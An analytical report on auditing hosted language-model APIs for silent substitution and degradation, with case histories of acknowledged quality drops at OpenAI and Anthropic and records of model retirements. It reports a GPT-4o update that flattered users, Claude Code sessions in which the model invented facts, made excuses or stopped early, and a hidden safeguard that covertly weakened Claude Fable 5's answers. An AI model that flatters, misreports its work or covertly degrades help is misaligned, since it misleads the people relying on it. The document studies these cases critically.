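| Claimed model | Answers | Substitute | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Short | Previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Long | Previous release, from an outside host | 69% | 93% |
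| Qwen3.8-27B | Long | Previous release, from its developer's platform | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Short | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Short | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Long | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 100% | 100% |

With 200 requests, median power across all 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions was 99%. The third row is an important exception because a model's previous release is an obvious substitute. Even when that release wrote a quarter of the long answers, the audit detected it at most 7% of the time.

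Mei and colleagues also recalibrated two older tests to tolerate the same honest variation. One was Model Equality Testing. The other, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), checks how each answer ranks among many answers from a local copy. Neither test detected any 10% substitution with 200 requests. This comparison may understate what the original tests can do, because Mei and colleagues adapted both tests and had developed a competing method.

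The audit counts versions with 8-bit or 4-bit weights as legitimate, which keeps false alarms low but also makes it largely insensitive to coarser rounding. With short answers, it flagged endpoints that openly used 4-bit weights in at most 1.3% of audits. A provider that secretly rounded its weights would probably pass too.

### How many alarms would be false?

Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms if few providers cheat. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 endpoints, of which 10 substitute another model for some requests. A test with 69% power catches about 7 of them. If its false-alarm rate is 6.9%, it also flags about 68 of the 990 honest endpoints, so nine out of ten accusations are wrong. In general, the share of alarms that are false is

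(1 − c)f / [(1 − c)f + cw],

where c is the share of endpoints that cheat, f is the false-alarm rate and w is the power. The table keeps the power at 69% and compares two of API-TAIL's false-alarm rates: 6.9%, the highest for any honest endpoint, and 0.3%, the highest in the tests with short Gemma answers.

| Endpoints that cheat | False alarms if the rate is 6.9% | False alarms if the rate is 0.3% |
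|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% of all alarms | 30% of all alarms |
| 10% | 47% | 4% |
| 40% | 13% | Less than 1% |

Repeating the audit helps if chance caused the first alarm. In the example with 10 cheats, auditing the flagged endpoints again with new prompts would still flag about five honest endpoints and five dishonest ones. Repetition does not help when a legitimate setting keeps causing the alarm. One provider in the API-TAIL experiment openly added its own system prompt, and the audit flagged its long answers 99% of the time.

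The same arithmetic makes some earlier findings more convincing. Gao and colleagues audited the 31 Llama endpoints at a false-alarm rate of 1%, so if every endpoint had been faithful, probably none would have failed, and at most one. Eleven failed, which is too many to attribute to chance. But detecting a difference doesn't establish whether anyone intended it, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge of their own method.

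### Models without a public copy

These methods suit open models because anyone with enough computing power can run the trusted copy. Nobody outside OpenAI can do that for GPT-6 Astra, but a tester checking a reseller can use the developer's own service as the reference.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested three "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that do not say where their answers come from. They sent 24 endpoints questions chosen to expose differences between models, then looked for the closest match in a database of known models. Eleven endpoints matched a model other than the one advertised. What two resellers sold as GPT-5, for example, resembled GLM-4, a much cheaper open model. On endpoints the researchers set up themselves, whose true model they knew, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. They present the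 mismatches as evidence of substitution but do not claim to know what the operators intended.

Passing the identity test did not guarantee the same quality. The method identified Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly at all three resellers, but the model answered only about 37% of questions in a medical examination correctly through the resellers, compared with 84% through Google's service. Something other than the model may have changed, such as the amount of reasoning, but the experiment could not show what.

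When the suspect is the developer itself, an outsider can only compare the service with an earlier version of the same service. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to do this. A program sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the program averages them over one period and compares the averages with those from the next. On small open models, this method often detected a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

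Hourly tests need a very strict threshold, because a 5% false-alarm rate would produce 438 false alarms a year for one unchanged endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Over four months, they found 37 suspected changes among 189 endpoints. All but three affected open models run by hosting companies, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

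Providers can block this method by withholding the probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a version that uses only text. The tester searches for prompts to which the model has two almost equally likely first words. With the temperature at its minimum, the model normally gives the same first word every time, but on these prompts it sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that only one of the words appears. If the two words are equally likely, the chance of seeing only one of them in 50 initial samples is about one in 560 trillion, so the tester can be confident that there was a tie to begin with.

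They found such prompts on 78% of 131 inexpensive endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. One matched a redirect listed in Together AI's public updates, which sent requests for a small Mistral model to a different model with twice as many weights. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, as many closed models do, because the tester could not see the first word the model produced.

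An outsider can detect that a closed model has changed, but not whether it was ever the model advertised. If a provider has sent a fifth of its traffic to a cheaper model since launch, today's answers will match last month's, so a test for change will miss the substitution.

### Evidence supplied by the provider

A provider that wants customers to trust it can help them check which model it is running. Karvonen and colleagues propose sharing the random seed, which determines the model's random choices. A verifier who runs the same weights with the same seed should get almost exactly the same tokens, and in their experiments more than 98% matched. They could distinguish 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens, or after two if the provider also sent a compressed record of the model's internal calculations. Sharing the seed costs the provider nothing extra, but the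 verifier still needs the weights.

Secure hardware removes that requirement. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software loaded at launch and signs it with a key that leads back to the manufacturer. The customer can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with a published one before sending a request.

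The protection slows the service only slightly. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-weight Llama model with and without it and found that, with 64 simultaneous requests, it cut output by about 3% and delayed the first token by 16%. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead of less than 7% for a model of that size and almost none for one with 70 billion weights. However, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Nvidia's H100 processors leave their main memory and the direct links between processors unencrypted, weaknesses that the next generation corrects.

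Cost is therefore not the main obstacle. Providers have to adopt the system, and customers have to know which fingerprint belongs to the advertised model. Customers can easily check this when the software and weights are public, but a closed provider would need someone trustworthy to vouch for its software and weights. Customers would also have to trust the chip maker. Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next* that the approach works only on certain processors, and not on others that providers use, such as Google's TPUs.

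Cryptographic proofs can verify which model produced an answer without special hardware or a trusted manufacturer. *NanoZK* (2026) sets out the basic procedure. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. It then sends each answer with a mathematical proof that a model with those weights produced the answer. Anyone can check the proof, and a "zero-knowledge" proof reveals nothing else about the model.

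Producing these proofs takes far more computation than producing the answers, although the amount is falling quickly. *Sable* (2026) compares systems by proving time per weight and token. At the rate it gives for zkLLM, a 2024 system, proving 1,000 tokens from a 32-billion-weight model would take about 16 minutes. At Sable's own rate, it would take between 15 and 24 seconds, partly because of a faster processor. But Sable's proofs are not yet zero-knowledge, so they do not suit a provider that keeps its weights secret. FlashProve, which hides the weights, still takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as an efficient service takes to process a prompt, according to Song.

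Providers can also accept a weaker guarantee in return for speed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that records a model's calculations in 5.8 milliseconds and later reveals a few of them for inspection, whereas zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove the same model's work. The guarantee depends on different models producing recognisably different internal values, an assumption that has experimental support but no mathematical proof.

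Song's system is designed for closed models. The provider commits to the weights, their precision, any hidden prompts and the rule for choosing tokens. It serves customers as usual while recording the calculations, then proves that a random sample of them was correct. If the provider did only half the work properly, its chance of passing 105 random checks would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. Even if it secretly tried again 2⁶⁴ times, its chance of ever passing would be about one in two trillion.

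These guarantees apply only when a provider skips a share of the computation at or above the chosen threshold. With Song's default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every answer and still pass. Lowering the threshold to a tenth would raise the number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights already took 450 seconds on a single graphics processor. Song has also not finished proving that this version of the system keeps the model secret.

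A commitment doesn't show customers whether the model is good. The provider could have chosen 4-bit weights from the start and advertised them as its best. But a hospital that had tested the committed model and was satisfied with it could check that later answers came largely from the same weights and settings. The provider would have to publish a new commitment to change the weights or settings, and the hospital would then know to repeat its tests.

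## Case reports: degradations that providers have acknowledged

Outside tests can show that a hosted model has changed, but usually only the provider can explain why. Since April 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of changes that made their models worse. These accounts are the best available evidence about motives, although each company was also protecting its reputation.

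### OpenAI, April 2025: a model that flattered its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT and since withdrawn. The updated model praised users' ideas regardless of merit and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. Users noticed within days and posted examples online. OpenAI edited the system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28, which took about 24 hours. It later said it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

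In May, OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company thought this had weakened another signal that limited flattery. Its usual evaluations had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the new version.

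This case is best explained as a mistake, since flattery saves no computation. But the trial shows that customers can misjudge quality even after using a product, so a provider's concern for its reputation protects them less. A provider that trains its models to win approval can therefore make them worse without meaning to, and may at first measure an improvement.

### Anthropic, August to September 2025: three faults at once

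In Anthropic's first case, three separate faults entered the systems that run its Claude models in August 2025. No new model was involved. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary of an Anthropic report written by Sam McAllister, gives the fullest timeline.

The first fault, which began on August 5, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer conversations. It affected about 0.8% of the model's requests until August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers made it far more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

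The second fault was a configuration error on the Google TPUs that Anthropic uses alongside chips from Nvidia and Amazon. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and obvious syntax errors in code.

The third fault affected token selection. The software picks out the most probable candidates for each token and then chooses among them at random. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method of finding the candidates. An error in the compiler, the program that translates code for TPUs, sometimes made this method drop the most probable token. A fix for a related problem had accidentally hidden the error since December 2024. Engineers removed that fix in late August because they believed they had dealt with the underlying cause, and the same prompt could then work in one request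 and fail in the next.

Anthropic learned of the faults from complaints, so it could not have warned users earlier. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the routine change it had made that day. On September 9, it announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had fixed two faults, and on September 12 it added Claude Opus 3 to the affected models. It had corrected the routing error on September 4, after 30 days, but the correction did not reach every platform until September 18.

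The harm was very uneven. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server, and follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so the problem could affect a user's whole session. Misrouting affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests made through Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% of those made through Google's. The service sold under the same model name therefore differed noticeably depending on where a customer bought it.

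Simon Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's reasons for taking so long to find the faults. Its evaluations missed them partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic may also have tested too little. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the programmer Mike Hearn remarked that there seemed to be no unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of a program.

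Many users suspected that Anthropic had weakened its models to cope with demand. They had some reason to, since Todd Underwood, the company's head of reliability, acknowledged capacity problems through much of July and August. Anthropic replied that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". Outsiders cannot check this directly, but the details of the faults support it. Producing stray Thai characters would not have saved computation, and Anthropic eventually fixed the third fault with an exact method that ran slightly less efficiently.

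Mistakes are again the best explanation, but incentives influenced where they happened. The second and third faults arose in code that Anthropic used to make its models run faster. A provider's efforts to save money can therefore lower quality by accident.

### Anthropic, March to April 2026: one decision and two accidents

Complaints about Claude Code returned in early 2026, and this time one cause was a deliberate choice. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium. On March 26, it introduced a bug that erased the model's earlier reasoning. On April 16, it added an instruction to be brief. The model's weights did not change, and none of this affected customers who used the API directly.

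Anthropic announced the lower effort in a dialog box inside Claude Code. When Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, defended the change on Hacker News (as bcherny), a user replied that he had learned of it only after his results "nosedived", which lost him about a day of work. Anthropic later added reminders and an easier way to change the setting, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic's account doesn't mention a similar notice for the other two changes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes a commenter who found it deceptive to change the system prompt after publishing benchmark scores obtained with an older one.

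Anthropic intended the second change to be harmless. It temporarily stores the processed form of a conversation so that it does not have to start again with every message, but discards this after a period of inactivity. When a user returns to a long session after an hour, Anthropic therefore has to process the conversation again, which is expensive. In an extreme case that Cherny described, resuming a 900,000-token conversation used up a significant part of the customer's allowance. Anthropic's solution was to drop old reasoning once, when the user returned, so that the system had less text to process.

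Because of a programming error, the system instead dropped the reasoning on every later turn. Claude kept editing files without a record of why it had made its earlier edits, and it became forgetful and repetitive. After each deletion, the stored version also no longer matched the conversation, so the system had to reprocess more text, which increased the computation that the change was supposed to save. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly early.

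The brevity instruction limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic had tested it internally for several weeks and found no harm. It found the 3% drop on one evaluation only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests.

The three changes lasted 34, 15 and 4 days. As in 2025, users noticed the decline first. Anthropic began investigating in early March but could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation, and neither its staff nor its evaluations reproduced the problem. Many employees were using a different version of Claude Code from the public one, and two unrelated changes hid the reasoning fault during tests. Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the error when given enough of the surrounding code,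 but Opus 4.6 did not.

Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's earlier responses. Anthropic said it had lowered the default effort because long thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. It also mentioned that medium effort made users' allowances last longer. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that speed was "a convenient excuse" for cutting the cost of idle sessions. Anthropic told Fortune that computing capacity was scarce across the industry.

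Both explanations predict less thinking, so the reversal is more informative. After complaints, Anthropic raised the default setting to high for most models and higher still for Opus 4.7, although this must have used more computation. Customers who could see the setting and compare results had some influence over it.

In the same post, Anthropic wrote that "we never intentionally degrade our models". That is hard to reconcile with its description of the first change, since its tests had shown that medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence". Anthropic foresaw the loss and went ahead, so this degradation was intentional, even if the company thought faster answers were worth it. The claim is more plausible if it means only that Anthropic does not secretly make its models worse.

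InfoQ also reports a complaint that Anthropic's account left out. Reddit users found that Claude Code passed tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in a detailed log. One of them pointed out that an automated system may build several later steps on a bad answer that a person working interactively could correct at once.

### What one set of logs could show

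The most detailed complaint of this period came from Stella Laurenzo, whom PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identifies as a senior director at the chip maker AMD. She published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file). A GitHub user, benvanik (2026), posted a fuller version with the same figures, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, and describes the data as his own. The logs show Claude doing less research before it changed code.

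| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Edits to files not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| March 8 to March 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

These measurements are more useful than a general impression because they count specific actions. InfoQ judged that the symptoms closely matched the three causes Anthropic had identified, but the dates match less well. The number of files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort. None of the three acknowledged changes can explain the February decline.

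Cherny's reply mentioned another possible cause. On February 9, with the release of Opus 4.6, Claude Code began letting the model decide how long to think instead of giving it a fixed budget. Cherny first described this as an improvement for most work. In a later comment, after examining five transcripts from another user, he reported that the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, even though the user had set the effort to high. He suggested returning to a fixed budget while the team investigated. Five transcripts cannot show how common the problem was, but they support a possible cause that began at roughly the right time.

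Between March 5 and March 12, Anthropic stopped showing Claude's reasoning in the interface. The analysis also blamed this change, though it may have had no effect on quality. In it, benvanik argued that quality fell as the reasoning disappeared, but Cherny answered that the change affected only the display. The change began a day after the reduction in default effort, so their effects are hard to separate in the logs. To estimate the length of hidden reasoning, benvanik used the length of a coded signature attached to each block, which had closely matched the true length while both were visible. He put the median at about 2,200 characters in early February and 720 by the end of the month. That estimate assumes the signature kept working the same way.

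The user's own work changed at the same time. In February, he ran one to three Claude sessions at once, and in early March he expanded to ten or more across ten projects. His requests rose from 1,498 to 119,341 a month. Some of the increase probably came from failed attempts, but running many unsupervised sessions could also have produced more errors even if the model had not changed. The record of good performance is also short, because Claude had deleted most of the January logs. It contains only about 1,200 edits, judging by the published percentages, compared with about 15,000 in the worst period.

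A program to catch Claude making excuses or stopping too early fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. Although striking, this figure is among the weakest, because the user wrote the program in response to those failures, adding each phrase it looks for after a specific incident. The earlier count of zero is therefore not a fair baseline.

The logs also provide a rare test of the prediction that quality falls at busy times. Before March 8, Claude reasoned about 10% more outside American working hours than during them. After that date it reasoned 18% less outside those hours, the opposite of what users had suspected. The analysis still inferred that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to load, because the estimates were low at 5 p.m. and 7 p.m. Pacific time. It called 5 p.m. the worst hour, although its figure for 7 p.m. was lower, and the highest hourly figure came from only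 13 blocks of reasoning. Claude wrote the text, which may explain why the inconsistency wasn't corrected. The evidence for rationing is therefore poor, but the evidence that this user's sessions got worse is much stronger.

### Anthropic, June 2026: deliberately weaker help

Anthropic's next degradation was deliberate from the start. It released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a safeguard that would weaken the model's answers to requests about building frontier (the most capable) language models, including requests about AI chip design and systems for training models across many machines. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, the safety document published with the model. According to the card, Fable would still answer these requests, but Anthropic might alter the prompt, push the model's internal calculations in a chosen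 direction or add a small set of extra trained weights.

Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in the system card, but Fable would not notify users when it applied to them. Readers found the passage within hours of the release. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so a few customers could have met it often. If 0.1% of organisations received all the weakened answers and sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would be affected, or 3% if they sent ten times the average.

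Most outside tests would also miss such a narrow change. An auditor who sent 200 typical requests would have about a 6% chance of triggering the safeguard at least once. An independent researcher training models might encounter it every day, but a law firm's clerk probably never would.

Anthropic announced on June 10 that it would make the safeguard visible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised the following day, states that chat users now see a notice when an older Opus model answers instead of Fable, and API customers receive a reason when Fable refuses. It also reports that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, which Anthropic corrected before launch, so the company had evidently spent time making the weakened model work smoothly.

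### Should a safeguard be visible?

In a statement quoted in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Anthropic explained why it had first chosen to hide the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard by rephrasing a request until the warning disappears, so it has to withstand many attempts. Anthropic said it could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives, because they wouldn't see whether rephrasing had worked.

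The system card contains some evidence of the drawbacks of visible safeguards. On a benchmark of programming tasks, Fable's safeguards interrupted 20.9% of attempts and passed the rest of each interrupted attempt to Opus 4.8. Fable scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards. Broad filters can therefore interrupt ordinary technical work often, although the benchmark did not test the AI-development safeguard separately. Interruptions were rarer in everyday use, with no fallback in more than 95% of Fable sessions in Anthropic's early data.

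Critics objected more to the deception than to the restriction. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without him being notified is "categorically misaligned". He accepted that Anthropic had the right to use visible filters, even oversensitive ones, and asked why it had not used one here. He also thought the difference in treatment made the safeguard look like a way to protect Anthropic's lead.

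Other critics, quoted by Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, questioned whether the policy could achieve its stated purpose of not speeding up AI development by companies with weaker safeguards. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its best model for the same research, so the frontier would keep advancing, with more of the power in one company's hands. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

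Anthropic could answer Howard by saying that it trusts its own precautions more than those of its rivals. It was concerned about the spread of dangerous capabilities as well as the speed of research. But this answer depends on a judgment about its rivals that Anthropic has an obvious interest in making. After the backlash, a company spokesperson added that the safeguards would stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Competition, safety and national security are all reasons for the same restriction, so outsiders cannot tell which one was decisive.

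The case for secrecy also leaves out the harm to people whose requests the safeguard never affects. A researcher stopped by a visible filter can use another model, but if a hidden one weakens an answer, she may abandon a good design because Claude told her it would not work. Once she knows that such a safeguard exists, she also has to wonder whether it caused each poor answer in her field, including those that are ordinary mistakes, so a safeguard that affects 0.03% of requests can make many more answers less useful.

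Publishing the policy also weakened its main advantage, because anyone determined enough to evade a visible filter could have read the system card and compared Fable's answers with another model's. Less attentive users would have remained unaware of the policy. Anthropic conceded that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", but warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the visible version. Lambert welcomed the change but said it did not fully restore trust. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

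### OpenAI, July 2026: a smaller number

The evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol is much thinner. OpenAI introduced the model with a new "max" setting that would give it the most time to reason. Settings like this can correspond to a hidden number. The programmer Armin Ronacher believes this number is called "juice" in OpenAI's models, because users can ask most of them for their juice value. In July 2026, Sol's value reportedly fell from 960 to 128 during an experiment.

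A model is an unreliable source on its own configuration. Cai and colleagues found that models rarely have information about their size or numerical precision. Reasoning effort may be different, because some systems include it in the model's instructions. If many users independently received the same two numbers, the model probably didn't invent them. But 128 may not mean 87% less thinking than 960, since the scale may not correspond directly to tokens. The numbers also don't show how many users the experiment included, how long it lasted or whether the answers got worse.

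Saving computation is a plausible motive, since OpenAI was short of capacity that month. But the experiment with shorter thinking could also have been meant to test whether the extra time helped. Without an explanation from OpenAI, we can't tell which from the number alone.

Users often receive something other than the standard service as part of an experiment. OpenAI tested the flattering GPT-4o this way, and Anthropic's system card mentions tests with users before a model's release. Telling participants which version they have could bias their ratings, so a provider has a legitimate reason not to tell them. But a temporary experiment can harm a participant who relies on the answers as much as a permanent change can, and it may never appear in the release notes.

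### Comparing the cases

The table measures each change from its introduction to the main fix or reversal, even where some platforms had to wait longer.

| Change | Duration | Were affected users told at the time? | Direct effect on computing costs | Best-fitting motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | About 4 days | No | None evident | Mistake |
| Claude requests misrouted | 30 days | No | None evident | Mistake |
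| Claude wrote stray characters | 8 days | No | None evident | Mistake in code meant to increase speed |
| Claude dropped likely tokens | About 10 to 18 days | No | Slight saving from the approximate method | Mistake in code meant to increase speed |
| Lower effort in Claude Code | 34 days | Yes | Saving | Speed, and possibly cost |
| Claude's reasoning erased | 15 days | No | Meant to save, but added work | Mistake in a cost-saving measure |
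| Brevity instruction | 4 days | No notice mentioned | Saving | Fewer tokens, with an unforeseen loss |
| Hidden limits in Fable 5 | 1 day until Anthropic announced the reversal | No, but the system card disclosed the policy | Unclear | Limiting harm, competition or both |
| Lower effort value in GPT-5.6 Sol | Unknown | Unknown | Probable saving | Unconfirmed |

The longest-lasting change in this list was the lower default effort that Anthropic announced. The notice gave users a way to avoid it, but Anthropic kept the new default because it thought most people would prefer it. The two quickest reversals with known dates were of behaviour that anyone could see or read about. Misrouting lasted a month because most requests still worked.

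Five of Anthropic's six engineering and product changes involved attempts to make the service faster or use fewer tokens. The sixth, a routing error, had no obvious connection with efficiency. Pressure to save computation led to frequent changes, and weak tests failed to catch the harmful ones, so the pattern lies between secret cuts in quality and pure accident. Anthropic has since promised broader evaluations, slower releases and more staff on the public version of Claude Code. Complaints gave the company a reason to spend money on these measures.

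### What never reaches the record

No provider in these cases admitted to secretly substituting a cheaper model to raise its profits. This is weak evidence of how often it happens, because a degradation is documented only if somebody notices it and the provider then confirms it. A provider can earn some credit by explaining an embarrassing error, but it has every reason to stay quiet about deliberately cheating its customers. Mistakes would therefore dominate the published accounts even if they were a minority of all changes.

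Openness can also make a provider look worse than its rivals. Suppose one provider has 10 degradations, identifies 6 and publishes all 6, while another has 30, identifies 6 and publishes 3. The second appears twice as reliable, although it had three times as many problems. Most of the cases here come from Anthropic, which may reflect its willingness to publish as much as its engineering. These cases show that degradations can escape a leading company's tests for weeks, but they are not enough to rank companies or estimate how often degradations occur.

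Complaints have the opposite bias, because people report decline even when nothing has changed. Suppose a million people each ask an unchanged model 20 difficult questions a week, and it answers 80% of them correctly. About 10,000 people will get at least nine wrong answers in a given week by chance alone. If one in ten of them posts about it, there will be 1,000 sincere reports of a sudden decline, while users who had an unusually good week have less reason to post.

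People also change how they use a model. As they come to trust it, they give it harder tasks and supervise it less, as benvanik did when he multiplied his sessions. Once a rumour of decline spreads, they may notice errors they would have ignored before. For these reasons, complaints in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had deteriorated remain unconfirmed. OpenAI did fix a fault with images in two GPT-6 models that month, but that would explain only complaints about images.

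Still, providers would be wrong to dismiss complaints as noise. In 2025, the surge in negative reports began on the day that misrouting became much more common. Before that, misrouting had affected 0.8% of requests for more than three weeks without Anthropic recognising a clear signal. Complaints may therefore reveal large degradations fairly well but miss small ones.

Users have been less reliable at identifying causes. In 2025, many blamed demand when the evidence pointed to faulty software, and in 2026 benvanik blamed hidden reasoning for a decline that probably had several other causes. The most useful complaints contained examples that engineers could reproduce. Anthropic said such reports allowed it to find and fix the Claude Code faults, which its own evaluations had missed.

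## The record of retirements and broken version pins

Retirements are easier to study than degradations because providers publish the dates. They also publish promises about notice, so an outsider can check the dates against the promises.

### Promised notice and actual lifespans

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice before the company retires a publicly released model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, meaning those it offers for ordinary business use, and three months for specialised variants. Its preview models may get only two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. Google promises at least two weeks' notice for previews, but its guide to model names sets no minimum for stable models.

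The table covers access through each company's own API. For OpenAI and Anthropic, access is counted from the date in the snapshot's name, which can be a few weeks before the public release. End dates after December 5, 2026 are scheduled.

| Model | Start | End | Time in service | Notice | Requests after the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 6, 2024 | January 14, 2027 | 29 months | 92 days | Fail |
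| o3 | April 16, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 20 months | 183 days | Fail |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months | 183 days | Fail |
| Claude Opus 3 | February 29, 2024 | January 5, 2026 | 22 months | 189 days | Fail |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 months | 61 days | Fail |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 months | 61 days | Fail |
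| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 17, 2025 | December 1, 2026 | 17 months | 29 days | Go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | 8 weeks | None in the release notes | Go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 13, 2026 | December 15, 2026 | 9 weeks | 14 days | Go to Gemini 4 Carbon |

Anthropic has given at least as much notice of retirements as it promised, but the margin has shrunk. It gave about six months' notice for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 in 2025, while its six announcements since December 2025 gave between 60 and 62 days. A customer who needs four months to test a replacement is therefore safer planning around the promised minimum than around the longer notice Anthropic gave in the past. Anthropic also publishes an earliest retirement date for each active model, which for recent models is about a year after release.

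OpenAI gave GPT-5 and o3 the six months' notice it had promised. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got only three months, although they are generally available, and OpenAI's list doesn't cite a safety or compliance reason for the shorter notice. Customers who trained their own versions of GPT-4o will lose them the day the model shuts down. They can't easily rebuild them at OpenAI, because from January 6, 2027, eight days before the shutdown, the company will no longer let its remaining fine-tuning customers start new training jobs.

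Google's assurances have been the least reliable. On September 18, 2026, Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, but said the models were "not deprecated" and would remain available until further notice. It gave that notice for Gemini 2.5 Pro 45 days later, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's announcements. Gemini 3.7 Flash lasted eight weeks, although it was one of the stable models that "usually don't change" and Google had advertised an introductory price for it until the end of the year. However, Google gave more than three months' notice for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lasted past June 17, 2026, the date Google Cloud had first set for its retirement on its platform.

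### An error or another model's answer

When OpenAI or Anthropic retires a model, software that still requests it gets an error. Google now often sends such requests to a newer model instead. This differs from substitution as defined earlier because Google announces the change and charges the newer model's price.

Either policy can hurt a customer who missed the announcement. An error might stop a hotel's booking assistant in the middle of the night, whereas a redirect would keep it running, perhaps with better answers. But an error would be safer for a hospital that had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for summarising medical notes. With a redirect, a model the hospital had never tested would write the summaries after December 1, and there would be no failure to alert the staff.

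Redirected requests do not always work as before. Releasebot lists several settings that Gemini 3.8 Flash handles differently from Gemini 2.5 Pro, including the one that controls thinking. The move from Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon should cause fewer technical problems. Both models cost the same per token, but Carbon can use more thinking tokens on hard tasks. If a job needed 20% more output tokens, a $100 bill for output would rise to $120.

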